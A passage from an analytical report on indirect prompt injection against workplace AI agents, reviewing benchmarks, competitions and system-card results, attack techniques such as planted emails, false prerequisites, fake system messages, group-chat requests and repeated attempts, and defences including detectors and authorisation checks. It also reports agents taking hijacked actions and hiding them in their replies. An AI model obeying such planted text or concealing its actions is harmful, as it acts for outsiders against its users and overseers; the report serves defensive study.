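OpenAI gives little data to support its account. Its one detailed example is a planted email that outside security researchers reported in 2025. The email was written to look like ordinary office business, and it worked on ChatGPT half the time. The user had asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source that might help, which gave the attack an unusually good chance of working. OpenAI also reports that most attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to get private information out of a conversation, and that most of those fail because the model refuses.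 It doesn't discuss attacks on workplace membership.

A separate experiment gives the social-engineering account some support. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested six models on copies of well-known websites, including Gmail, LinkedIn and Google Calendar. Each planted message combined one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or scarcity, with one of five techniques for manipulating language models. Agents clicked a planted button or link, which counted as a successful attack, in 25% of 3,780 runs. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

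The choice of persuasion principle made some difference to the success rate. Appeals to what other people do succeeded in about 32% of the runs that used them, and appeals to a shared identity in about 18%. But every message used some form of persuasion, so the experiment can't show how often the same attacks would have succeeded without it.

Success also varied by technique. Messages that told the agent to ignore its instructions did worst, making up 11.6% of all successes, compared with 20% under an even split. That fits OpenAI's view that blunt commands have become much less effective. However, the most successful technique, with 24.5% of successes, was adding a fixed block of text to the end of the message, which has no obvious counterpart in human fraud. Agents seem vulnerable to some tricks that work on people and to others that wouldn't.

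Korgul and colleagues also tested rewording the message to mention the user's actual task, changing no more than a fifth of the wording. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. This is the best evidence here that a claim works better when it seems to be part of the task, as a false prerequisite does.

The evidence is still thin. Each model saw only 35 messages per version of each task, and Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from so few. GPT-5's results hardly changed, with successes rising from one to two on the calendar task and staying at zero on the other. Korgul and colleagues also call these the two most vulnerable tasks in their collection, which is hard to reconcile with starting rates so far below the 25% average.

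### Mistaking who is speaking

Ye and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call role confusion. In their view, a model follows a planted instruction because it mistakes who wrote it. The text is labeled as a tool result, but it sounds like the user or is presented as the user's words, so the model trusts it as it would a message from the user.

To test this, they trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributes a passage to. In four models, text written like a user's message but labelled as a tool result still registered mostly as the user's, with average scores between 76% and 88%. If the labels had worked as intended, those scores would have been near zero.

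They then ran 1,000 hijacking attempts against an agent that was summarising web pages. The planted command, to send out a private file, stayed the same while the text around it varied. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the model was least inclined to take the command for the user's, and 70% of the time when it was most inclined to. The classifiers measured this inclination before the model had written anything.

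Ye and colleagues found that the pattern held even among attempts in which the surrounding text named the same speaker. This partly rules out the possibility that the text affected success in some other way and changed the classifiers' readings as a side effect. They probed four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and left larger models to future work.

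Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injection mostly do so by recognising familiar attacks, and that they don't reliably identify outside text as coming from outside. Such a model has to learn each new attack separately. It may also mistake real users' requests for attacks. If it learns to treat every request to upload a file as an attack, it will treat the user's own request that way too.

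### Where the two explanations agree and differ

OpenAI and Ye and colleagues agree that checking for known attack wording won't be enough, because attackers can always write something new. They disagree about what the agent gets wrong. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who knows that a customer is speaking and is wrong only about whether the customer is telling the truth. According to Ye and colleagues, the agent may mistake the customer for its employer, or even for itself.

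The Slack case fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. Its planted passages contained false claims about the task, like those a fraudster would make, and were also made to look like messages from the user, the system and the agent's own earlier output. The nonsensical remedy is perhaps easier to explain as role confusion, since a person told to fix an error by inviting and then removing a stranger would probably ask why. In a related test by Ye and colleagues, models that mistook planted text for their own reasoning accepted absurd justifications almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

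The refund case looks much more like social engineering. The false report arrived as part of a tool result and looked like one. Even a model that could tell perfectly who was speaking would have taken it as information from the payment tool, which is what tools are supposed to supply. Better role perception probably wouldn't have stopped this attack, though it might have stopped the Slack one.

Agents therefore probably obey text that poses as an instruction because of role confusion, and act on false facts because of social engineering. An attacker can combine the two.

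The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Ye and colleagues want developers to build models that keep track of where text came from. OpenAI wants limits on what an agent can do once someone has misled it, although it also expects an extremely intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. If Ye and colleagues are right, greater intelligence might not help much by itself, because a model can reason well and still be wrong about whose request it is considering.

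### Real prerequisites and real errors

An agent that ignored every outside claim that it must do something first, or that something has gone wrong, would avoid these deceptions but be bad at its job, because legitimate tasks often involve such claims. A shop may require customers to log in before they can check out, a website may email a passcode that the agent has to enter before it can continue, and payments sometimes fail. None of this appears in the user's request, so the agent has to learn it from the text it reads along the way.

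Li and colleagues argue that most instructions an agent finds in outside text are of this helpful kind, and that earlier tests largely left such instructions out. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds. A defence that ignores all outside instructions can therefore appear to have almost no drawbacks when tested on AgentDojo. AgentDyn's 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and daily errands, and each includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent needs to complete the task.

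Two of the filters tested couldn't tell these instructions from attacks. When no attack was present, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a filter, none with one of these filters, and 10% with the other.

When the agents met an unexpected step, such as a request for a passcode, they often stopped and asked the user to confirm it. Li and colleagues told them to carry on without asking, because many tasks would otherwise never have finished. That was reasonable for a test of filters, but it removed a safeguard that might have caught some false prerequisites. A company that gives its agents the same instruction, to spare its staff constant questions, also removes that safeguard.

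Blocking every action that draws on text an attacker could have reached doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues calculated that a checker with this rule would have stopped between 84% and 100% of the actions that should have gone ahead, because agents doing legitimate work read the same files, messages and tool results.

A false prerequisite can be worded exactly like a real one, so the wording alone can't distinguish them. In the Slack case, comparing the agent's action with the user's request would have exposed the problem, even without knowing whether the policy or the error was real, because reading a web page never requires changing a workspace's membership. The same comparison would not have caught the false repair in the refund case, because the user had asked for refunds and the agent issued one. The agent would have had to check with the payment processor whether the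 money had come back.

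## How well models and filters recognise the deception

An agent can sometimes recognise a planted claim without checking a second source. Many planted texts contain suspicious wording or requests unrelated to the task, and developers train their models to notice these signs. A company can also add a filter, a separate program that checks what the agent reads for signs of an attack.

Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to hijacking by the attack success rate, but the rate depends on the test as well as the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, includes three tests of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with attack success rates of about 4%, 27% and 52%. The tests differed in who wrote the attacks, how many tries each attack had, and what the agent was doing when it encountered them.

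### Attacks written for one model

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released three months earlier. The model was among the best at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace setting, then tried the attacks on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%.

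The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's Slack, Travel and Banking settings, although the testers had developed them only for Workspace. CAISI takes this as a sign that real attackers may not need detailed information about the system they target.

Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so the 81% can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The jump from 11% still supports Ye and colleagues' view that models resist injection mostly by recognising familiar attacks.

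### Repeated attempts

CAISI also looked more closely at five of the attacker's tasks. They ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one try per attack and 80% with 25 tries.

Repetition helps the attacker because a model's output is partly random, so the same agent can ignore a planted instruction on one run and obey it on the next. If each try independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 25 tries works is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. With a 1% chance per try, it is about 22%.

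By the same arithmetic, an attack with a 57% chance of working on every try would almost certainly work at least once in 25 tries. The average reached only 80%, so the attack must have worked often in some cases and almost never in others, where extra tries make little difference.

If every attack on a company's agent has a moderate chance of success, anyone persistent will eventually get through. If the agent instead reliably refuses some actions and readily performs others, the company needs to know whether inviting outsiders is one of the actions it refuses, which an average success rate doesn't show. CAISI found large differences between the five tasks. Running a malicious script had a high success rate, while stealing large amounts of data had a low one. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because a ransom demand does far more damage than a harmless email.

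Attackers can easily repeat their attempts in the settings where workplace agents operate. Someone who can file one support ticket can usually file another, though staff might notice 25 strange tickets from the same customer. Each time an agent reads a planted web page, the attacker gets another try without doing any more work.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The competition had 41 scenarios, but the main results leave out four from an opening round.

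In each scenario, the agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker could write in one place that the agent would read, such as an email in the user's inbox. The harmful action was always related to the task. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user missed the deadline. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

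Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, followed by the smaller Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Overall, agents that called tools were easier to attack (4.8%) than agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's resistance to attack and its general ability, and that link could easily be chance. The developer seemed to matter more, presumably because developers train their models differently.

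The attackers could read the whole preceding conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, including its arguments. Someone attacking a real company would have to discover or guess most of this, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn.

"Upper bound" seems too strong, though, because the rates count every attempt, including drafts people tried while working out what to write. Somebody eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, even against the most resistant models.

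The rates are lower still if the agent must also hide the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed this about half the time. Some attacks only work if they are concealed, but a workspace invitation is sent whether or not the agent mentions it, so the 16% figure is probably the better guide to administrative actions. If the agent does report the invitation, the user has a chance to cancel it.

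The competition's results also depended heavily on the skill and patience of its human attackers. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to find weaknesses in other models, on an internal copy of the competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL. On Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, 16% worked, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

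The competition doesn't show how models handle staged attacks, because the attacker wrote only one passage and the agent had only one turn. The attacker couldn't lead the agent from a web page to an inbox and then to a second page, as in the Slack case. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning off. The rerun attacks succeeded slightly less often against Kimi K2 with reasoning on (30%) than off (35%), but one model is too few to generalise from.

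### Newer models

OpenAI now uses GPT-Red to test its models before release and has dropped some older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks planted in outside content succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time. When the user typed the attack directly into the chat, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 0.05%. TechRepublic notes that these rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach at a real company.

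Only 0.21% of the planted attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because OpenAI had trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker. Gray Swan also tested Astra for OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. With up to 15 tries per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had extra safeguards switched on in this test, so attacks might succeed more often against the model alone.

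A third test in the same document closely resembles an injection test, though it wasn't designed as one. The agent had to complete a browsing task and could reach a simulated message board with instructions to do things like disclose private information or approve access that it shouldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra sometimes interacted with the board but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to draw out bad behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would go wrong in ordinary use. But the result shows that a model with a 3.77% average can have a serious weakness that the average doesn't reflect.

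The improvement doesn't extend to every model in the family. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. If the test was the same, attacks succeeded against Sol nearly fourteen times as often as against Astra. A company that switches its agent to a different model in the same family could lose much of its protection.

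In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks varied greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated software through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. As in CAISI's tests, the rate stayed well below 100% after many attempts, which suggests that some of the attacks had almost no chance of working.

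Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate for adaptive attacks on coding work of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that worked, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked could be much higher, as it was in the public competition. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Across all its tests of attacks on agents, though, the company considers the model broadly comparable to Opus 4.8.

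| Model | Test | Tries | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
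| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Not stated | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both have rates below 1%, but they faced different attackers on different tasks, so this table can't be used to rank the two companies' models. None of these tests specifically covers inviting or removing members.

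Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, but a newer model isn't certain to be more resistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as having observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in GPT-6.2. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get the model to break its own rules, so this isn't direct evidence about hijacking, but it shows that resistance to manipulation can decline between versions.

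An agent with Astra's 0.21% average, one of the best current rates, would follow about one in 500 attacks as good as OpenAI's. Few companies would see that many serious attempts in a short time, and most of the text their agents read contains no attack. But an attacker who needs only one invitation can keep trying and choose the approach that works best against that model.

### Strangers in shared chats

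A model can recognise an outsider's instruction only if the software around it records that an outsider wrote it. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent program that failed to do this. The researchers installed it on a real server and connected it to working test accounts on Slack, WhatsApp, Telegram and Gmail, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks with each of five models. The attackers' goals included forwarding a summary of private emails, transferring money, and turning off the server's firewall and automatic security updates. The researchers used a language model to judge the results, and where an attack had a concrete effect, they also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

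| Where the attack was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
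| All except group chat | 154 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

Every attack through a group chat succeeded, whichever model the agent used. The attacker only had to mention the agent in the chat and ask for the harmful action, without a false prerequisite or a false repair. This worked even from an account that could not message the agent privately.

Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason in OpenClaw's code. The program labelled emails and files as tool results, but it passed other people's group messages to the model with the same role as messages from the agent's own user. The models therefore treated a stranger's request much as they had been trained to treat a request from their user.

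Group chats accounted for 15 of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures. Excluding group chats lowers its failure rate from 10.7% to 1.9%. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 still have failure rates of 20% or more, so those models had trouble with planted text even when OpenClaw labelled it correctly.

The fault in OpenClaw can be fixed, and other agent programs may handle group messages better. But the mistake is easy to make in workplace software. An agent in a company's Slack channel has to take some requests from people other than the employee who set it up, and the channel may include outside guests. Treating all of them as the user is convenient, but it lets everyone in the channel direct the agent.

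Results for other channels also vary too much for one number to describe a model. GLM-5 followed half of the instructions planted in local files but only 6% of those in emails. Zhao and colleagues point out that the four repository cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and they call for repeated runs, which would show how much of the variation is chance.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence with GPT-5.3-Codex. One part searches incoming text for known signs of injection, and another checks each tool call against a set of rules before it runs. Together they stopped every attack. But the rules were tailored to these attacks, and the filter only raises warnings that the rule check can use as input. The result is therefore mostly evidence about checking tool calls before they run, and it can't show how well the filter alone recognises deception.

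### Filters on what the agent reads

AgentLAB gives clearer evidence about filters, because Jiang and colleagues tested two defences against task injection separately. One repeats the user's request at every round to keep the agent on its real task. The other is a detector, a small language model trained to find malicious instructions in the agent's tool outputs. The table shows how often task injection succeeded against each defence.

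| Model | No defence | Request repeated | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 86.8% | 68.1% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |
| Gemini-3 | 43.1% | 31.9% | 13.8% |
| Claude-4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Repeating the request helped a little with three models and hardly at all with GPT-5.1. On Qwen-3, the attack's success rate rose by two percentage points, which could be chance. The weak effect makes sense if the agent has accepted a false prerequisite. An agent that believes it must search an inbox before it can report on a web page will probably still believe so after being reminded to report on the page.

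The detector was far more effective, preventing 59% to 93% of otherwise successful attacks on the five models where task injection worked at all.

Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that defences designed for single-step attacks are hard to adapt to long ones. This is a fair summary of their results as a whole, which also cover malicious users and other kinds of attack. For example, a filter for harmful requests lowered the success rate of intent hijacking on GPT-4o only from 74.0% to 71.0%. But the conclusion is too pessimistic about task injection, because an existing type of detector stopped most of those attacks without being redesigned for long ones.

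The detector was less effective against memory poisoning. It halved the attack success rate on GPT-4o, from 63.3% to 31.6%, but only reduced it from 48.0% to 41.2% on Qwen-3. Repeating the user's request worked better on five of the six models, and on Claude-4.5 it cut the rate from 38.8% to 8.1%. The reason may be that text planted in an agent's memory looks like a note about the user's preferences, with no obvious command for a detector to find. This can't be the whole explanation, because objective drifting doesn't rely on open commands either, and the detector reduced its success rate on Qwen-3 from 92.2% to 25.3%.

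There is reason to be careful with the good results, because the comparison measures attack success but not how often the agent completes its tasks when there is no attack. It therefore does not show how much legitimate text the detector would flag. Filters can seriously disrupt legitimate work, and one tested in AgentDyn stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks. Attackers also generally weaken a detector when they adapt to it, as Dziemian and colleagues note of defences with a previously reported attack success rate of 0%.

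Detectors that look for instructions may also find little in the most plausible deceptions. They might flag the fake system messages in the Slack attack, but the refund case contained only a false report of a failed payment.

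## Permission and authorisation

Even a good detector misses some planted text, and the outcome then depends on the software that receives the agent's tool calls. In the Slack case, that software carried out all three membership changes because the agent's credential allowed them, although the user had only asked the agent to read a web page.

Software permits a call when the credential behind it covers that kind of action. A user authorises a call by asking for it or accepting it. Ordinary access control treats any permitted call as authorised, which usually works for people because someone who signs in and clicks "invite" almost certainly wants to send the invitation. An agent can send the same request with the same credential when its user does not want the invitation sent.

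Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, likewise note that an agent can hold a valid token but lack the authority for a specific request. Researchers don't all use the words this way. *Delegation Without Trust*, in its 2026 threat model, describes a hijacked agent with the words "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended". This is the same situation, but "authorized" here refers to what the software allows.

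### The compiler and the billing file

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, illustrates the problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute. They could also name a file to receive its debugging output.
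2. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.
3. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records.
4. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the output replaced the billing records.

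The compiler had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it. It was supposed to use the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using.

An agent that reads an outsider's text while holding an employee's credential is in a similar position:

| | Tymshare's compiler | The agent in the Slack example |
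|---|---|---|
| Where its authority came from | A licence to write in its directory | An employee's token |
| Who chose what to do with it | The user who named the billing file | The outsider who wrote the web page |
| What the system checked | Whether the compiler could write there | Whether the token covered invitations |
| What happened | The billing records were lost | An outsider joined the workspace |

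Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler couldn't reject every file outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Rejecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written and became dangerous only when Tymshare added the licence. Similarly, an agent that reads web pages can't invite anyone until somebody connects an invitation tool.

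Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability identifies an object and carries the right to use it, so a user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of just its name. A user without access to the billing records would have no such capability to give. Similarly, a web page's author can name a workspace, but has no right to invite people to it and so can't pass that right to the agent.

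The comparison isn't exact, because the person who misused the compiler was its legitimate user, while the outsider is not the agent's user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for cases like Hardy's, in which the user lacks a permission that the agent has. Its example is an employee who gets an agent to reveal everyone's salaries. By that definition, the Slack agent isn't a confused deputy if the employee could have sent the invitation. Still, applying the term more broadly seems reasonable, because the agent is carrying out the choice of an outsider who couldn't have sent the invitation.

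### Why a hijacked call is unauthorised

The argument that a hijacked call is unauthorised, even when every permission check passes, has three premises:

- The software checks whether the credential covers the call, but not whether the user wanted it.
- Writing text that an agent reads doesn't give the writer authority over the agent.
- The user neither asked for the action nor accepted it.

There is good evidence that software commonly works as the argument assumes. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's standard code ran a call that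 redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add a check, so agents don't have to work this way.

Many services issue access tokens through OAuth, a standard for letting an application act on a user's behalf. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth determines whether an application may act for a user on a resource when the token is issued. It doesn't revisit that decision based on what the agent has done since.

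An employee who connects an agent does not authorise every call it later makes, because people connect an agent so that it can do things for them. Similarly, if an employee pays for a holiday with a company credit card, the bank will approve the payment, but that does not mean the company agreed to the holiday.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) shows that an agent can have permission to take actions its user has not authorised. In one test, the user asked a browser agent to summarise a page, and a false prerequisite on that page led it to approve another application's access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked it to complete any pending setup tasks, and planted text supplied an outside web address to receive the account's billing events. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unwanted action in all 73 attacked runs without a defence. When harmless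 text replaced the attack text, they attempted it in none of 92 runs.

A consent screen is meant to obtain a decision from the account holder, but the test server treated any click in the user's session as that decision. A real service might ask for the password again, but this one did not. Telling the model that only the user's task could authorise a grant did not reliably prevent the attacks. With that instruction, 7 of 10 attacks on Haiku still succeeded, although only 1 of 10 did on a version of the pages with more explicit labels.

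As a starting point, it is hard to dispute that writing a page gives the writer no authority over an agent that reads it. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this premise to sellers, who may publish what they like about their products but gain no right to direct a customer's agent. The premise needs an exception, because users can choose to let someone else's text guide their agent.

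### What a request covers

The hardest thing to establish is often whether the user asked for an action, because requests leave a lot out. Someone who asks an agent to order dinner ingredients presumably also accepts that it will search for recipes and check what is in the kitchen.

Siu and colleagues propose a formal rule under which an agent may act on an instruction only if the instruction comes from an authenticated source or the action serves the user's task. A cooking agent may therefore use the temperature given on a recipe website, but an agent summarising emails may not follow an unauthenticated instruction to send out customer data.

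One of Siu and colleagues' examples shows that their rule is too loose. In it, a recipe page leads the agent to pay for the ingredients with a particular card. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but they also say that the payment serves the task, so their rule would allow it.

It helps to ask who may choose each part of an action. Hossen does this by listing the details that matter, such as the application and account in an access grant. The user who asked for pending setup tasks had authorised that kind of work but hadn't chosen where the billing events should go. In a related test, the user authorised access to one account, but the page specified another. Haiku approved access to the account on the page in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 never did.

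Hossen counts any such detail as unauthorised unless the user's task names it. This rule is safe for billing data but would be too strict for many ordinary jobs, where the user expects the agent to find an address in an official guide.

This approach also avoids the need to work out which text caused the agent to act. If a user asks the agent to invite Dora, the invitation is authorised even if a web page also tells the agent to invite her. Siu and colleagues' framework depends on knowing which text caused the action, and they acknowledge that no perfect method exists for determining this.

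The refund case is less clear. The user asked for refunds, presumably meaning those the shop owed, so the second payment fell outside the request. But if the payment service had wrongly reported a failed refund by accident, the agent would have made the same payment, and most people would call that an error. The request covered the payment only if the shop still owed the refund, and the agent was wrong about that.

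A user's acceptance can also be less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues planted text that steered an assistant towards a seller's product, without changing any facts about the product or giving the seller access to private information. Across three test environments, the share of cases in which users chose that product rose by an average of 33.7 to 77.4 percentage points. The users were language models, so the effect may differ in size for people. A real user who accepted such a recommendation would have authorised the purchase, but on advice that an outsider had shaped.

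### Bills, policies and tickets

Suppose a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in their electricity bill. The user has authorised a payment, even though the supplier provides the amount and the account number. A sensible interpretation of the request covers only what people normally do with bills. It excludes an instruction in the bill to invite the supplier to the company's workspace, even though the literal wording of the request includes it.

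The user also meant the supplier's instructions, not something a third party had added to the file. *ROPE* separates these two issues as authorisation and integrity. A signed advertisement has integrity because the signature shows who sent it, but the user never asked the agent to act on it. The user has authorised the bill as a source, but the agent may have no proof of who wrote the text. *ROPE*'s defence treats an unsigned file as untrusted even when the user names it. That would stop a forged account number, but it could also block payment of a genuine bill.

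The policy in Charlie's inbox in the Slack case was invented, but a real one could have constrained the agent even if the user hadn't mentioned it. Companies have authority over how their employees work, and Surapani and colleagues note that a company's policy can prohibit something a user requests.

But Charlie may have no power to make policy, and a rule that somebody must change the workspace's membership doesn't authorise this agent to do it during a reading task. The agent should tell the employee about the rule and let them decide. A company that wants its agents to follow a policy can put it in their standing instructions, which outsiders can't edit. This fits the approach in OpenAI's Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, tools ranked below users in an early version, and models were to treat instructions in tool outputs as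 information by default.

Tickets that ask for access are probably the most common hard case in workplace software. A new employee who asks to join six channels can't authorise that access, but their manager can by approving the ticket. In Ravenna's suggested use, the agent acts only after such an approval, so its authority comes from the manager, and the ticket describes what the manager agreed to.

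This works only if the agent can tell a real approval from a sentence claiming that the manager has approved. It should read the approval from a field that the ticketing system controls, not from the ticket's description. It should also add the employee only to the channels listed when the manager approved the ticket. Otherwise, someone could get an innocent request approved and then add more channels to it.

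An agent that learns from past work can also learn to carry out any task it finds in a document after users repeatedly ask it to carry out tasks written there. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) calls this "authorization conflation" and tests for it by giving agents the same text with and without a request to act on it. It reports that learning from conversations with such requests made personal agents less robust to indirect prompt injection.

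### Ignoring every outside instruction

A company could avoid all these judgments by making its agent ignore any instruction not from the user. AgentDyn shows the drawbacks of this approach. Li and colleagues wrote 20 user tasks for each of its three settings and paired them with 28 attacker goals, giving 560 attack cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one to two applications in AgentDojo.

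Many of the helpful instructions in these tasks come from the services the agent is using, for example when a code-hosting site sends a link for accepting an invitation. Others come from people. In one task, the user says John has emailed about updating a repository and asks the agent to follow John's instructions.

In one helpful email, a friend asks the user to buy her a light bulb and supplies the username and password for her own shopping account. The email has several features of a fraud, and a filter that saw only the email would have good reason to flag it. It is legitimate because the user wants the errand done.

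ROPE sorts the same 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. In 22, the user names the action and every detail. In another 30, the user names the action but leaves the agent to find a detail, such as an email address. In the remaining eight, the action itself is in text written by someone else, as with John's email. The agent therefore relies on outside text for a detail or the action itself in 38 of the 60 tasks.

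An agent that ignored every outside instruction would fail all 60 AgentDyn tasks, because Li and colleagues designed them to require following such instructions. AgentDyn therefore doesn't measure how often office work depends on outside instructions, but they are common enough that few companies could accept a general-purpose agent that ignored them all.

An agent can't safely follow every instruction from a trusted service. In one AgentDyn message, the code-hosting site reports a conflict between two versions of a project and suggests either fetching the other version first or overwriting it. Fetching is a routine step in uploading the user's work, but overwriting could destroy a colleague's. The user may have authorised only the fetch, though both suggestions come from the same genuine source.

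A better rule would let outside text help the agent do what the user authorised, but not expand that authorisation. Someone still has to decide what the user authorised, and the agent's identity determines how much information a service can have about that.

### Whose identity the agent uses

A service decides what to permit partly by who appears to be making the request. Companies can arrange this in three main ways.

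| The agent acts as | Whose permissions limit it | Whom the service's log names |
|---|---|---|
| The requesting user | The user's | The user |
| A shared service account | The account's, whoever is asking | The account |
| Itself, on a user's behalf | Those the user has delegated | The user and the agent |

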